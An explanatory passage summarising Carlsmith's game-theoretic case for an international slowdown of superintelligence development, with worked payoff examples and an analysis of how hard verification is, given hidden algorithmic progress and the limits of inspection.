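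Carlsmith argues that such a deal may be easier than people assume. In one example, a country that rushes to superintelligence runs a 50% risk of human extinction. If its rival gets there first, the risk is 60%, and if neither rushes, it is 10%. Suppose the country values a future led by itself at 1, a future led by its rival at 0.5, and the future after a joint slowdown at halfway between the two. If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 and holding back 0.675, so the country should hold back too. If the rival rushes, holding back is worth only 0.2, and rushing is better. Each side's best choice is to do what it expects the other to do, so a government can cause a race by assuming the other will race.

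With these risks, a government whose rival holds back does better to hold back too, as long as it values a future led by the rival at more than a ninth of a future led by itself. A government will rush anyway if it considers its rival's victory almost as bad as extinction or doesn't believe in the danger.

Verification is harder than the choice itself. Inspectors can find large data centres, but research on algorithms is easy to hide. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years. One with a hundredth would need about four and a half years. The estimate's uncertainty range is five to 14 months, so the project with a tenth could take from 17 months to nearly four years. A pause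 would probably slow research on algorithms too, though AI researchers could speed it up.

If an agreement also lets development resume, international inspectors would need to examine each country's most valuable secrets before approving its next system, and each government would expect the other's spies to be among the inspectors. Leaked methods would also help any hidden project. The countries could instead share their methods openly, but the leader would lose much of its advantage. Or they could stop development with no agreed way to restart it.

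Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could use controls on computing power to prevent the most dangerous AI for at least a few years. A pause lasting decades might be impossible to enforce. If Lifland is right that safety needs many years, the coalition would have to keep tightening its limits as algorithms improved, and might still run out of time.
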